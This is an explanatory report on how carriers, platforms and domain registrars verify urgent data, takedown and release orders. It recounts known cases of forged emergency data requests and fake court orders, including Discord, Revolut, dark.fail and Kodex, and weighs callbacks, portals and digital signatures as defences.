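# Forged emergency orders: how carriers and cloud providers check urgent takedown, shutdown and release instructions

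## What an emergency order is and how a recipient can check it

An emergency order is a request or command from someone who claims official authority and wants the recipient to act before the usual legal or technical checks are complete. Kodex is a firm that helps technology companies screen police requests for forgeries. On 1 October 2025 a domain registrar (a company that sells and manages internet domain names) obeyed a fraudulent legal order to seize Kodex's own domain, kodexglobal.com. According to Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025), the registrar's freeze took the firm's website, portal and some of its email offline from 8:54 a.m. to 12:47 p.m. Eastern time, but ownership of the domain did not change.

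Telephone carriers, cloud providers and social media platforms face the same kind of decision as that registrar, some of them many times a day. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the American carrier Verizon received more than 127,000 police demands for customer data in the second half of 2023. More than 36,000 of those were emergency requests, or about 200 a day.

### Data, a stop or a release

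An order can ask for data, for a stop, or for a release.

Data here means information about a user, such as the email address behind an account, the internet addresses a phone has used, or the phone's current location. American police normally need a warrant or a subpoena to get it. In an emergency data request (EDR), an officer provides neither and instead states that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Title 18 of the U.S. Code permits a provider to disclose information to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that such a danger requires disclosure without delay. The provider may also decline, even if the request is worded as an order.

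A takedown order requires the recipient to remove content or make a website, domain or account unreachable, while a shutdown order requires it to switch off a whole network, service, data centre or AI system. What the recipient does depends on its role. A hosting company deletes or hides a page, while a registrar or registry can place a domain on "hold". The registry keeps the master list of domains for an ending such as .com, and a hold takes the domain's name servers out of that list, as Jothan (2025) explained on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. The site's computers may still be running, but browsers can no longer find them. BTW Media described a genuine order of this type from July 2026, when the Texas Attorney General's office announced a court writ directing Verisign, which maintains the .com registry, to put one website's domain on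 a lock, hold or similar status. When a domain is blocked at the registry, its owner cannot fix the problem through the registrar alone.

Carriers receive the broadest stop orders. Governments tell them to block an app, slow mobile data, degrade text messages or shut down the whole network, according to *Mandated service restriction orders (network shutdowns)*, a policy paper from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

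A release instruction lifts a block, unlocks an asset or restores a service. Release instructions get much less attention than stop orders, although a forged one removes the protection that the stop provided. When a government orders a shutdown, Vodafone plans for the release from the start, trying to control the shutdown carefully enough to restore the network quickly once the order ends. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), on terrorist content online, a host that has removed material must restore it immediately if the authority in the host's home country finds that the removal order broke the rules.

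The possible senders far outnumber the recipients. Courts, prosecutors, police forces, ministries and regulators can all issue orders of some kind. The European Union's *Removal Order* (2021), the form that European authorities use, has tick-boxes for a judge or court, a law enforcement authority and an "other competent authority". KrebsOnSecurity (2022) noted that the United States alone has roughly 18,000 separate police organisations. The rest of the world has many thousands more, so a compliance clerk at a platform will never have heard of most of them.

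### Why the fast track skips checks

Ordinary legal requests take time because people review the documents. A registrar normally has up to 30 days to answer a request for a domain owner's private details, according to Kevin Murphy's post *Cops get special Whois access rights* (2026). That is too long for a rescue or an attempted suicide, the cases Vodafone gives for disclosing live location. The European deadline for terrorist material is one hour from receipt of the order, on the reasoning that such content spreads fast.

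Emergency data requests (EDRs) are faster than warrants partly because they skip some verification. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to American companies, defines an EDR as a way to get information immediately by "bypassing additional reviews of the request for legitimacy". The recipient of an EDR relies on the officer's word, whereas a judge has already looked at the facts behind a warrant and the recipient can ask the court whether the document exists.

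Under the European rules, an authority that has never sent a removal order to a particular host must normally explain the procedures and deadlines at least 12 hours before sending one. It can skip this step in a justified emergency, so a small hosting company's first contact from a foreign police unit may be an order with a one-hour deadline.

Secrecy removes another safeguard, because the person most likely to spot a mistake hears about it late or never. According to the GSMA, some operators could face criminal penalties or lose their licence for disclosing that they had received a shutdown order. The European form has a box that forbids the host to tell the user whose content it took down. Apple's policy, in its *Legal Process Guidelines* for governments outside the United States, is to tell users about an emergency disclosure after 90 days, with exceptions. These rules have sensible purposes,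 such as not tipping off a kidnapper.

### Five questions about any order

To be sure of an order, a recipient has to answer five questions:

- Who sent it? Answering this is authentication: checking that the order comes from the person or body it names.
- Does the sender have the power to give it? This is authorisation. A police officer may be exactly who she claims to be and still need a judge's approval, or belong to a force with no jurisdiction over the recipient.
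- Is the text unaltered? Changing one account name or web address in a genuine order makes it a different order.
- Is it current? An order can expire, or its issuer can withdraw it. Someone can also copy a genuine order and send it again later, which engineers call a replay.
- Do the facts justify it? There has to be a real emergency, and the action demanded has to have something to do with it.

*Access to Domain Name Registrant Private Data*, a set of slides that Farzaneh Badii presented at an ICANN meeting in June 2026, treats authentication and authorisation as separate checks, both of which a request must pass. People often confuse the two, perhaps because a badge seems to settle both. *Human Rights in ICANN*, a presentation by ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group at the same meeting, explains that the checks are separate because a registrar can correctly identify a police force that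 is acting without judicial authorisation or hunting political dissidents.

A well-designed order includes information for answering all five questions. A European removal order must identify the issuing authority and cite the regulation as its legal basis. It must also have an electronic signature, a date and a time stamp, and give the exact web address and the reasons for calling the content terrorist. The GSMA asks governments for similar details in shutdown orders, which should be in writing, state their legal basis and end date, and be traceable to the person who authorised them. A forger can fill in the same fields, so these details don't prove that an order is genuine, but they give the recipient something to check.

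An order can pass some of these tests and fail others. The FBI found a criminal offering to sell "real stolen subpoena documents" to people who wanted to pose as police. Such a document may be authentic and have a sound legal basis, but be out of date or held by someone with no right to use it. An order can also fail only because its facts are wrong, as when a hoaxer convinces a real officer with full powers that a child is missing, and the officer sends a current, unaltered request.

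### What each check proves

Most recipients first check the sender's email address. Apple requires officers to send its *Emergency Government / Law Enforcement Information Request* form from their official government or police account. If the message's technical headers confirm it, an address at a police domain shows that the message came from an account on that agency's system, but not who sent it. The FBI warned in 2024 that criminals were probably sending requests from compromised accounts, which are genuine official mailboxes under someone else's control, and one seller claimed to have mailboxes from more than 25 countries. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, told KrebsOnSecurity that in nine months he had alerted the American cybersecurity agency CISA more than a dozen times to hacked .gov addresses it did not know about. The check is still useful because it shuts out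 everyone who has not gained access to an agency's email.

Letterhead, a picture of a signature and a case number show only that the sender has seen a real document or can imitate one. The FBI advises reviewers to look for doctored logos and signatures, and for laws that do not fit the supposed sender, such as a foreign police force quoting American statutes. These checks catch careless forgers. In a March 2024 case, a forger sent PayPal a false request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement through which one country's authorities obtain evidence in another. The request concerned child trafficking and included a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it, but the FBI does not explain how the forgery was detected. A case number becomes evidence only when someone checks it with the court or agency that supposedly issued it.

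In a callback, the recipient confirms the order through a contact it already held, such as the agency's main number in its own files. A forger who controls one mailbox would then have to control the agency's switchboard as well. If the person who answers knows the case, the same call can also confirm the sender's power to issue the order, its wording and the facts behind it. A callback is weaker if the requester supplies the number. On Apple's emergency form, the requesting officer enters a supervisor's name, email address and telephone number, and an impostor could enter an accomplice's. Apple tells the officer only that it may contact this supervisor if it hands over data. The FBI advises contacting both the sender and the originating authority when in doubt; if the sender's mailbox has been stolen, contacting the authority is the useful check. Late at night, though, the officer on the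 desk may know nothing about the case.

Portals that require registration check an official's identity once, at enrolment, before any urgent request arrives. Kodex also scores each requester, ranking officials with a long record of valid requests above those sending a first EDR. The login proves only that a request came through an enrolled account. In September 2025 Google confirmed that criminals had obtained their own account on its police request portal, though they reached no user data, as reported in TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*. The failure was at enrolment, so any later request from that account would have looked properly registered.

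Two parties who deal with each other often can agree on a shared secret, such as a password or a code word. Anyone who gives the secret presumably belongs to the group that knows it. But a secret given with an order doesn't protect the order's text, and anyone who overhears it can reuse it unless the parties change it each time. Shared secrets also scale badly. Donahue said that 60 technology companies route their police requests through Kodex. If each company shared a separate secret with each of 18,000 police organisations, they would need more than a million secrets.

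A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The check fails if even one letter of the signed text has changed, so the signature ties the key to those exact words. An image of a handwritten signature isn't tied to the text and can be pasted into another document. American lawmakers complained in 2021 that forgers had pasted judges' signatures into false court orders, which were then used to authorise illegal wiretaps and take down legitimate websites. If the signed text includes a time and a reference number, a recipient that records the orders it has carried out can also recognise an old order sent again. A valid signature doesn't show that the facts stated in the order are true. It also doesn't show that the sender has the power to issue the order, unless a trusted body has linked the key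 to a particular office. Anyone who steals the key can make valid signatures with it.

Requiring two people to approve an order checks more directly whether the official has the power to issue it and whether its facts are right. BT, the British carrier, describes the United Kingdom's "double-lock" on surveillance warrants, in which a government minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner, an independent senior judge, must also authorise it, so one mistaken or corrupt official cannot put a warrant into effect alone. A forger can put two names on a document as easily as one, so the company receiving the order benefits only if it can verify each approval separately.

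### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a man phones a school and says that a pupil's mother has been in an accident, that he is the girl's uncle, and that he will collect her in ten minutes. If he is a stranger and the secretary hands the girl over, that is a false acceptance, which means acting on a forged order. If he really is her uncle and the secretary turns him away, that is a false rejection, and the girl may not reach the hospital in time. A callback means ringing the girl's father on the number in the school's file, rather than ringing a number the man supplies.

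Companies are in the secretary's position but have much less information. Verizon provided records in response to about 90 percent of the police demands it received in late 2023, but that figure includes ordinary demands as well as emergencies and doesn't measure how many were forged. Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity that 485 of the 1,597 EDRs it handled in twelve months, about 30 percent, failed a second level of verification. That figure is more informative, but it doesn't measure forgery either, because a genuine officer who misses a call or makes a mistake on the form could also fail. That would be a false rejection of a request made to help someone in danger.

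Stricter checking usually stops more forged orders but delays or blocks more genuine ones, and how strict to be depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. Apple will consider an emergency request for data on the strength of a completed form, but it requires a court order or its equivalent before it restricts or deletes an account. Jothan wrote that registrars and registries ask for evidence before they apply a hold because a mistaken one hurts the public. European law stops the one-hour clock while a host seeks clarification of an order that contains manifest errors or too little information to carry out.

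ICANN's deadlines for answering urgent requests will not apply until there is a mechanism to authenticate whoever sends them. Its draft rules (ICANN, 2025) reserved urgent requests for an "authenticated requestor", a police force or other competent authority whose identity an approved mechanism has confirmed. Under the final policy, published in May 2026, registrars will have to acknowledge an urgent request within two hours and answer it within 24 hours, or within 72 in exceptional circumstances, according to ICANN's notice to registrars (ICANN, 2026). ICANN planned to start testing a trial version of the mechanism with police agencies in December 2026, its board chair Tripti Sinha wrote in *Urgent Requests Follow-up* (2026).

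## Forged emergency data requests to technology companies

American law on user data, unlike ICANN's policy on urgent requests, doesn't require a mechanism for authenticating the sender to be in place first. For years, carriers, email services and social networks have answered emergency data requests (EDRs) without a common way to confirm who sent them. By spring 2021, criminals were openly selling forged EDRs.

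### An exception to a general ban

Congress passed the relevant law, the Stored Communications Act, in 1986. American courts had held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches generally doesn't cover information a person has shared with a third party, and anyone who sends an email shares it with the company that carries it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that Congress wrote the Act to protect such messages where the Constitution might not. Section 2702 forbids companies that offer communication or cloud services to the public from knowingly disclosing stored messages, but lists exceptions.

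Police normally obtain user data under section 2703, which an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual describes as a code of criminal procedure for compelling disclosure. An officer needs a court warrant based on probable cause to read a message that an email provider has held for 180 days or less. Older messages and customer records can require less, sometimes only a subpoena, but the provider must still comply.

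An emergency data request relies on the exception for emergencies, so the officer cannot force the provider to comply, although Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data* (2022) describes compliance as accepted industry practice. The provider must believe in good faith that the danger exists, but no particular document has to support that belief. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a panel that reviewed major hacking campaigns for the US government, noted that a provider may act on what a worried parent tells it.

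No judge reviews the request, so the officer's statement goes straight to the company's compliance desk, where whoever is on duty decides whether to comply. The Act's "good faith" wording applies to the belief about the danger, and the Act doesn't specify what a company must do to verify that the sender is a government body. A company can therefore insist on a callback or just glance at the letterhead. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the process was not standardised across the industry and often had no method of authentication or validation.

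Emergency data requests (EDRs) can reach much more data now than in 1986. The Congressional Research Service cites scholars who point out that providers used to store little and now routinely store everything. Phones also record where their owners go. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to obtain a suspect's past phone locations from a carrier, partly because a phone logs them simply by being switched on. Someone sending an EDR can ask a carrier for the same kind of record without a warrant.

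### Getting past the compliance desk

Most companies begin by checking the sender's address, so forgers try to send from a real police address. Security researchers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that they were tracking at least 112 domains, including those of law enforcement agencies abroad, from which attackers had sent fraudulent emergency data requests. Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that thieves mostly get into police accounts by tricking officers into giving up their passwords through phishing, or by buying passwords that malware has collected. Forgers can pick the weakest agency they find, so the whole system is only as secure as the least secure police officer's email account, as the former federal prosecutor Mark Rasch told KrebsOnSecurity (2022).

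A forged request sent from a compromised police email account passes the technical checks for a faked sender, because it leaves through the department's own mail server. If the company replies with a question, the intruder receives it and can answer in the officer's name.

The value of checking the sender's email address depends on how many forgers use stolen mailboxes. Suppose that 1 percent of emergency data requests (EDRs) are forged, and that all genuine requests but only a tenth of forgeries pass the check. A request that passes then has about a 0.1 percent chance of being forged. If every forger has a stolen mailbox, all the forgeries pass too, and the chance stays at 1 percent. The 1 percent rate is hypothetical, but Verizon received about 200 EDRs a day in late 2023, and at that volume it would mean two forgeries a day.

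Forgers without a stolen mailbox can register a domain that looks like an agency's. A message from that domain also passes the technical tests, because it really did come from the domain it claims. Lookalikes are easier to create in the United States because police forces there have no common style of address. Some use .gov, a restricted ending, while others use .us, .org or even .com, as the technology news site TechSpot noted in its account of a WIRED investigation. A company can catch a lookalike by comparing it with a list of the agencies' real domains, but this doesn't detect a forged request sent from a stolen mailbox.

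Many of the people who send forged requests have never broken into anything. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in March 2021 a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom advertised an Argentine government mailbox for $150, and a month later was offering to send the requests for customers at $100 to $250 each. It also found that by 2024 a seller called Pwnstar was asking $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request and promising refunds for failures. Advertised prices are poor evidence of what customers pay, and the roughly tenfold rise could mean either that the checks had become harder to pass or that customers had become richer.

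In March 2022, a seller known as Bug was offering mailboxes at Saudi Arabia's education ministry, a Brazilian education secretariat and an Indian police department, KrebsOnSecurity reported. Education agencies have no obvious role in emergencies such as kidnappings. A reviewer who checked whether the sender had the power to make the request, as well as whether the address was official, would have had good reason to refuse requests from the education mailboxes. Bug also warned buyers that requests about inactive accounts got rejected, so some companies were apparently testing whether the claimed emergency was plausible.

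The documents are easy to forge because police crests can be copied and legal citations are in public records. Forgers don't always claim an emergency, either. The FBI noted that criminals use the term "emergency data request" (EDR) loosely, to cover subpoenas and treaty requests as well as actual emergency requests. TechSpot reported that the group at the centre of the WIRED investigation told the magazine it had used fabricated search warrants to get text messages and call logs. A company that checks emergency requests closely but accepts warrants with little scrutiny is still vulnerable to forgery.

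### The known disclosures, 2022 to 2026

More is publicly known about the failed check at Discord than in any other case. Early in 2022 the chat platform received an EDR for the internet address history of any accounts tied to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana, and supplied the data. A hacker called KT, who gave the document to KrebsOnSecurity, claimed that Discord normally answered such requests within 30 minutes to an hour. Discord said it had verified that the request came from a genuine police account and learned only afterwards that an intruder controlled the account. Its staff had followed the procedure, which checked the email account but not who was using it.

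On 30 March 2022, the day after KrebsOnSecurity published that story, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had also complied with forged EDRs. Hackers linked to Lapsus$, an extortion group whose known members were mostly in Britain and Brazil, had used compromised police accounts to get user information from all three companies. A second Bloomberg report in April, quoted in Slashdot's *Tech Giants Duped Into Giving Up Data Used to Sexually Extort Minors*, added Google, Snap and Twitter to the list, citing three anonymous sources. Criminals had used the data to target particular women and children and to pressure some of them into making sexual images. In one case, according to Malwarebytes, they also pressured the victim to self-injure. Victims who refused faced harassment, including swatting, where someone reports a false emergency so that armed police go to the victim's home.

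Account details that seem harmless to a reviewer can help a criminal take over a customer's phone number if a carrier releases them in response to a forged request. The Cyber Safety Review Board described how Lapsus$ gathered a victim's name, phone number and account details, in some cases through fraudulent emergency data requests, and used them in a SIM swap, which moves a person's number to a phone the criminal controls. To carry out the swap, the group also needed access to the carrier's customer management tools, which it got by hijacking the accounts of employees and contractors. It then received login codes meant for the victim and used them to get into the victim's online accounts.

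By the time the FBI sent its notice about forged requests to American companies on 4 November 2024, criminals were already selling instruction in how to make them. In August 2023, one was charging $100 to teach people how to write an emergency data request and get information on any social media account. In October 2023, another advertised that a .gov mailbox would let its buyer "become" a law enforcement officer. The FBI saw a further increase in such posts in August 2024. In the cases behind the notice, companies had exposed customers' personal details because compromised government email addresses had passed their checks. The FBI advised companies to get to know their local FBI field office before they needed it, and organisations of all kinds to adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

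The same notice describes PayPal's refusal of a forged treaty request, one of the few documented cases in which a company stopped the forger. Companies have little reason to publicise forgeries, whether they succeed or fail, so the known cases are better evidence of how forgeries succeed than of how often they do.

The next group to attract attention did not need a real police mailbox. In 2025 Charter Communications, an American cable and internet company, received an email that appeared to come from an officer in Jacksonville, Florida. Within minutes Charter had handed over a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address. The sender, who called himself Exempt, belonged to a group that sells people's personal details. He told WIRED that the job had taken 20 minutes, according to TechSpot. His group had registered a copy of the sheriff's domain with a different ending,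 and it used the names and badge numbers of real officers. Charter could have detected the forgery by comparing the domain with the sheriff's real one, but not by checking the officers' names.

The group also faked the sheriff's phone number. That can fool someone who trusts caller ID, but it doesn't redirect calls made to the real number, so a company that called that number would still have reached the sheriff's office. The group's files included a video of a call in which a technology firm's employee tried to verify a fake subpoena, and a recording of an Amazon representative calling to confirm an emailed request. Both calls reached the forgers, presumably because they had also supplied the phone number.

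Exempt said similar methods had worked against Apple, Amazon and the video platform Rumble. The evidence he shared indicated that Apple had released a customer's home address, phone number and other iCloud account details. Amazon said it had noticed irregularities and blocked the impersonator, but this does not establish whether it released any data first. Exempt also claimed his group had made as many as 500 requests and earned more than $18,000 in one month. He has reason to exaggerate because he sells the service, but WIRED saw documents and recordings that supported some of his account. Charter declined to comment.

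In September 2026, Revolut, a British financial technology company with more than 80 million customers, confirmed that an outsider had obtained customer data by using an email address on a genuine government agency's domain. It did not name the agency. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reported that images posted on Telegram by the supposed perpetrators pointed to an Italian domain, but that none of the Italian authorities a reporter contacted replied. The perpetrators appear to have targeted wealthy people, many of them in the cryptocurrency business, and said they wanted Revolut to pay them to keep the data private.

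Four years after the Discord case, the same check failed in the same way at Revolut, and the data was far more sensitive than an internet address history. Revolut's notices to affected customers listed copies of passports and driving licences, identity-check selfies, bank statements and full transaction histories, including Bitcoin activity. Revolut said that only a limited number of customers were affected. One of them, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Marc Zeller, complained that the leak came right after Revolut had told him to supply a lot of data or lose his account within 20 days. Financial companies have to know who their customers are, so a forger who gets past a bank's compliance desk can collect everything needed to impersonate someone.

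The amount of data a company sends also matters. A current location or phone number can help find someone in danger, but bank statements seldom can. If a request citing imminent death asks for bank statements, the reviewer ought to ask what the officer plans to do with them.

Forged requests can also target money held by financial companies. Donahue told KrebsOnSecurity that prospective clients of Kodex worried about forged requests to freeze an account. In the scheme he described, an impersonator first asks only for a freeze, a small request that makes the company's staff feel helpful. Days or weeks later the same impersonator, whom the staff now think they know, asks them to move the money to a wallet that investigators supposedly control.

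### Portals and their accounts

Some of the largest companies take police requests through their own portals instead of an open mailbox. Others use shared portals. The best documented is Kodex, whose own domain a registrar later froze in response to a forged order. Officers who want customer records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, have to open a Kodex account.

When Revolut discovered the fraud, it blocked the address and alerted the agency concerned, but Martin found that nobody knew whether the same domain had been used against other financial companies. Companies that route their requests through one portal have a clear advantage because they can pool what they learn about each requester. Donahue said that if one Kodex client gets a fake request, Kodex can prevent the same thing from happening to another.

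Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity that it had suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users in a year, including 1,521 from the Asia-Pacific region and 460 from American agencies. It handled only 1,597 emergency data requests (EDRs) that year, so many of the suspensions must have been for reasons other than a forged EDR. About 30 percent of the EDRs Kodex handled failed a second check, but Verizon alone received more than 20 times as many in six months, and nobody knows whether a similar share of those were doubtful.

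SEARCH, a nonprofit that supports criminal justice agencies, keeps a public list of the legal-response teams at more than 700 companies. Kodex reviewed the list and found that over 80 percent of the companies still accept data requests by email, TechSpot reported. Kodex sells an alternative to email, so it has an interest in the result. Companies that accept email may still check requests in other ways, but an attacker with a stolen police email account can submit a request to most companies on the list.

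To use a portal, a forger has to get an account rather than write a convincing email. In 2025, criminals enrolled a false account on Google's police portal. Sellers on criminal forums offer Kodex accounts that they say are hacked or fraudulently created, sometimes with redacted screenshots as proof. Exempt said that his group had sent requests through Kodex from compromised police accounts until Kodex locked it out. The group also claimed to be negotiating with an American deputy, offering to remove his personal details from the internet if he rented out his access. No login system can stop an officer who agrees to such a deal, because the officer is the account's authorized user.

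Kodex tries to catch some of this by scoring requesters, favouring those with a long record of valid requests. The scores should work well against newly created accounts. They work less well against a hijacked account with a good history, because the thief inherits its score. A patient impersonator of the kind Donahue described could also try to earn a good score by acting honestly at first. The scores also count against a real officer from a small town who has never handled a missing-child case before.

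Hackers also target the portals that police use to search records. In May 2022 the US Drug Enforcement Administration was investigating reports that hackers had entered one of its portals, which draws on 16 federal law enforcement databases. In March 2023 prosecutors charged two American men over the breach. According to KrebsOnSecurity, both were allegedly part of a criminal organisation that specialised in forged EDRs and used them to threaten and extort people. A police login gives such a group access to government records and makes its requests for companies' records more convincing.

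### Speed against checks

Police use emergency data requests (EDRs) when ordinary subpoenas and warrants, which can take days to process, would be too slow. An officer looking for an abducted child, for example, may need to know within minutes where a phone is. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, deplored the abuse of EDRs against children but told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Malwarebytes, that EDRs "get used in real life-threatening emergencies every day". Senator Ron Wyden, who has proposed a law requiring digital signatures on court orders, likewise told KrebsOnSecurity that no one wants companies to refuse a genuine request when someone's safety is at stake.

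The number of emergency data requests (EDRs) also supports the argument against slowing them all down. Verizon received 36,000 in the second half of 2023, more than a quarter of the police demands it received. If even a small fraction of them involved a life that a quick answer could save, a rule that slowed every request would lead to deaths. No one seems to have published a count of lives saved, and Verizon's figure doesn't separate real emergencies from requests that an officer marked urgent for convenience.

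Privacy advocates can reply that a forged request also endangers people. Someone who obtains a home address can stalk the resident or send armed police to the door, and a company can't recall data once it has sent it. The person concerned usually doesn't know about the request and can't object, so only the company can protect them. The FBI warned that criminals claim urgency so that reviewers will skip checks, which makes urgency a poor reason to skip them.

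A check also need not take long. If KT was right about Discord's response times, Discord would have had time to phone the police department's main number before responding. The labour is modest for a company of Verizon's size. Two hundred callbacks a day at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, or six to seven people working eight-hour shifts.

Police can reasonably object that a callback may reach nobody who can help. Rasch told KrebsOnSecurity that there is no validated master list of people authorised to make emergency requests, and that any such list would change all the time. A two-officer department may not answer at three in the morning, and a foreign force may answer in a language the reviewer doesn't speak. A strict callback rule would turn away genuine officers from these small and foreign forces, but would hardly affect officers from large city forces.

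Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the only way to clean up the system was for the FBI to vouch for the identity of every state and local officer. He doubted that even this would work, because the FBI would have to judge in real time whether a request really came from a tiny department. In November 2021 hackers exploited a coding error in the bureau's own law enforcement portal to send a false alert to thousands of state and local agencies from a real fbi.gov address. Weaver called the problem fundamentally unfixable unless the country rethinks how it handles identity online. Donahue founded Kodex on the opposite view. The evidence since then partly supports both views. Portals have caught many suspect accounts, but Revolut still released passport copies to a stranger with an official email address.

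Another way to keep the fast track open is to leave the checks light and rely on punishment to deter forgers. Weaver believed that fear of arrest probably kept forged EDRs from being more common, since sending one takes more nerve than skill. That deterrent is weakest for teenagers, who have sent many of the known forgeries. According to KT, the British teenager who was selling requests in 2021 had been arrested several times and gone straight back to it. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the lighter penalties for juveniles may not deter them from reoffending.

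Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that a company should call the agency when it can, but they disagree about what it should do when nobody answers. One compromise is to release only what a rescuer needs immediately, such as the phone's current location, and withhold everything else until someone at the agency confirms the request. That rule would have given nothing to a forger who asked Revolut for bank statements, but it would still give the location to a stalker posing as a police officer, who may want nothing else.

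## Forged court orders and letters sent to domain registrars and registries

Domain registrars and registries control the addresses where people find other companies online. A forger who deceives one can knock a company offline, or take over its website and email, without breaking into its computers.

### Freezing and moving a domain

To look up a domain name, a computer uses the registry's list to find the domain's name servers, which give the numerical addresses of its website and of the machines that receive its email. The domain's owner normally changes the registry's entry through a registrar. Anyone else who gains control of the entry can redirect the domain's visitors and email to their own machines. Verisign, the .com registry, has warned that an attacker who takes over the right name servers can hijack a domain completely.

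A freeze can be a lock, which blocks changes to the domain's registration entry but leaves the website running, or a hold, which stops the website and its email until someone lifts it. When GoDaddy lifted the holds on thousands of dormant .xxx domains, the number of working .xxx domains grew from about 6,500 to almost 36,000, according to Domain Incite.

A transfer moves the domain to a different registrar. The old registrar unlocks the domain and issues an authorisation code, and anyone who has the code can ask a new registrar to take the domain over. After the transfer, the new registrar takes instructions from its own customer, and the old one can't change anything.

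Many logins also depend on a domain, because online services send password-reset links and login codes by email. While a domain is on hold, the company's staff stop receiving these messages, and no one can reach a login page at the domain. If the domain is transferred to a thief, the thief can receive the messages instead.

### The Cologne order and dark.fail

In 2021 dark.fail was a directory of links to dark web markets, which people reach through anonymity software such as Tor. Its owner had registered the domain through Njalla, a privacy service that holds domains in its own name. Njalla bought .fail domains through Tucows, one of the world's largest registrars. Njalla's co-founder Peter Sunde pieced together what happened next in tweets that OnlineDomain (2021) reproduced. On 28 April Tucows received what looked like an order from the district court of Cologne. It listed three domains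 to hand over and forbade Tucows to tell their owners.

Tucows obeyed the order. According to a statement by Njalla in OnlineDomain's *Hijacked domains*, it moved the domains to its compliance department and then gave them to the sender, who immediately transferred them to two other registrars, Epik and Namecheap. The attacker then changed every market link on dark.fail to lead to a copy of that market. The copies captured visitors' passwords and messages and replaced the markets' payment addresses with the attacker's own, dark.fail's administrator wrote in a message that Motherboard published. The security firm Flare reported in *Major Hack Jeopardizes Future of Dark Web Marketplaces* that a second large directory was lost to a forged German order in the same week.

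Even a careful reader would probably have missed the forgery. The order was written in correct German and cited a provision that authorities had previously used against the streaming site kino.to. KnowBe4, a security training company, reported that the forger had copied a real order. Sunde said the Tucows employee who handled it spoke German.

The order gave a domain for the court that closely resembled the real one, and Sunde, without having seen the email, assumed the sender had emailed from it. Visiting the false domain would not have helped, because the forger had set it to forward visitors to the real court's website. Tucows could have found the real domain and a callback number in an independent listing for the court.

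The administrator had protected his account with two-factor login and encryption, but the attacker never needed to get into it. Njalla might have stopped the transfer if it had known about the order. Tucows believed that the secrecy clause barred it from telling Njalla, although Njalla was both its customer and the legal owner of the domain. Sunde was certain that Njalla would have spotted the forgery, though he had an interest in saying so because he was trying to set up his own registrar. Still, an owner is better placed to spot a forgery than a clerk handling many court orders, because it knows whether it is in a dispute with a German court and has a strong reason to check.

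A secrecy clause helps a forger a great deal and takes only a sentence to add. It keeps the domain owner from learning about the order and makes the recipient nervous about asking others about it. But the recipient can still call the court to check. Tucows could have asked the Cologne court whether the order was real without revealing anything to the owners.

Some genuine orders are secret too, so a registrar can't refuse every secret order. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25*, Google applied under seal, without the defendants present, for an order against people it accused of distributing malware. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) granted a temporary order on 30 May. A reader commenting on OnlineDomain's report suggested treating any document with a gag or a deadline as suspect. That is sensible if it means phoning the court before acting on the document.

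Njalla alerted Tucows soon after the websites' content changed. Epik quickly returned the domain it had received, but Namecheap took longer to return dark.fail. Sunde said that Namecheap first disputed that the order was fake and then reported finding no phishing content, even though the forger had also registered the false court domain with the company. Namecheap later denied disputing that the order was fake, according to Protos' *Darknet market directory hacked with fake court order to steal Bitcoin*. The owner got dark.fail back on 4 May, six days after the order arrived. Tucows called the attack "an intricate phishing scheme presented under the guise of a secret court order" and said it had introduced new processes.

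Another clue was that the domains moved to Namecheap used a service that hides the owner's name, which Sunde thought unusual for a court. Tucows could have returned the domains itself if it had left them with its own compliance department until the court confirmed the order.

### A false winner writes to Verisign

Forgers can also exploit a genuine court order. In November 2022, a federal court in Washington state ruled for MG Premium, a subsidiary of the pornography company MindGeek, against Vasily Kharchenko, who had not appeared to defend himself. Kharchenko was the suspected operator of several video sites that MG Premium accused of piracy. The court ordered him to pay more than $32 million and required Verisign to sign over the sites' domains, including daftsex.com.

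On 10 November, days after the ruling, Verisign received a forged release instruction in the form of a letter in MG Premium's name. It asked Verisign to unlock the domains and send the authorisation codes to an email address that did not belong to MG Premium, according to TorrentFreak's *Someone tried to hijack a domain seizure order posing as rightsholder* (2022). The sender only had to pose as MG Premium, without forging a court order, because the ruling was real and the court records showed who had won and which company had to act.

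The attempt failed because the real MG Premium was already in touch with Verisign. It might have succeeded if the impostor had written first. MG Premium reported the letter to the court and said it suspected Kharchenko, but the sender's identity remains unknown. A registry can guard against such letters by taking the winning party's contact details from the court file and sending codes only to the lawyers named there.

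Some government orders leave a similar opening. A seizure warrant published by the US Department of Justice required a registrar to point domains at name servers the FBI had chosen and to block other changes. It also required the registrar to use any new name servers that an agent later designated in writing, including by email. A registrar that has checked the warrant with the court still has to check any later email separately.

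### The Kodex freeze

A registrar froze Kodex's domain in October 2025 after receiving a fraudulent order. Briefly's *Kodex outage blamed on AWS social engineering attack*, a digest of a report by The Register, identifies the registrar as the cloud company AWS. Kodex did not name the registrar or the court or agency behind the order. An AWS spokesperson told The Register that the company had corrected the error quickly after learning of it and was "taking steps to ensure that it doesn't happen again".

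AWS failed to verify the order properly before freezing the domain. The attackers also tried to transfer the domain to another registrar. According to Briefly, a successful transfer might have let them intercept Kodex's email and take over accounts through password resets. That could have been far worse than an outage, because Kodex's portal handles police requests from more than 15,000 agencies.

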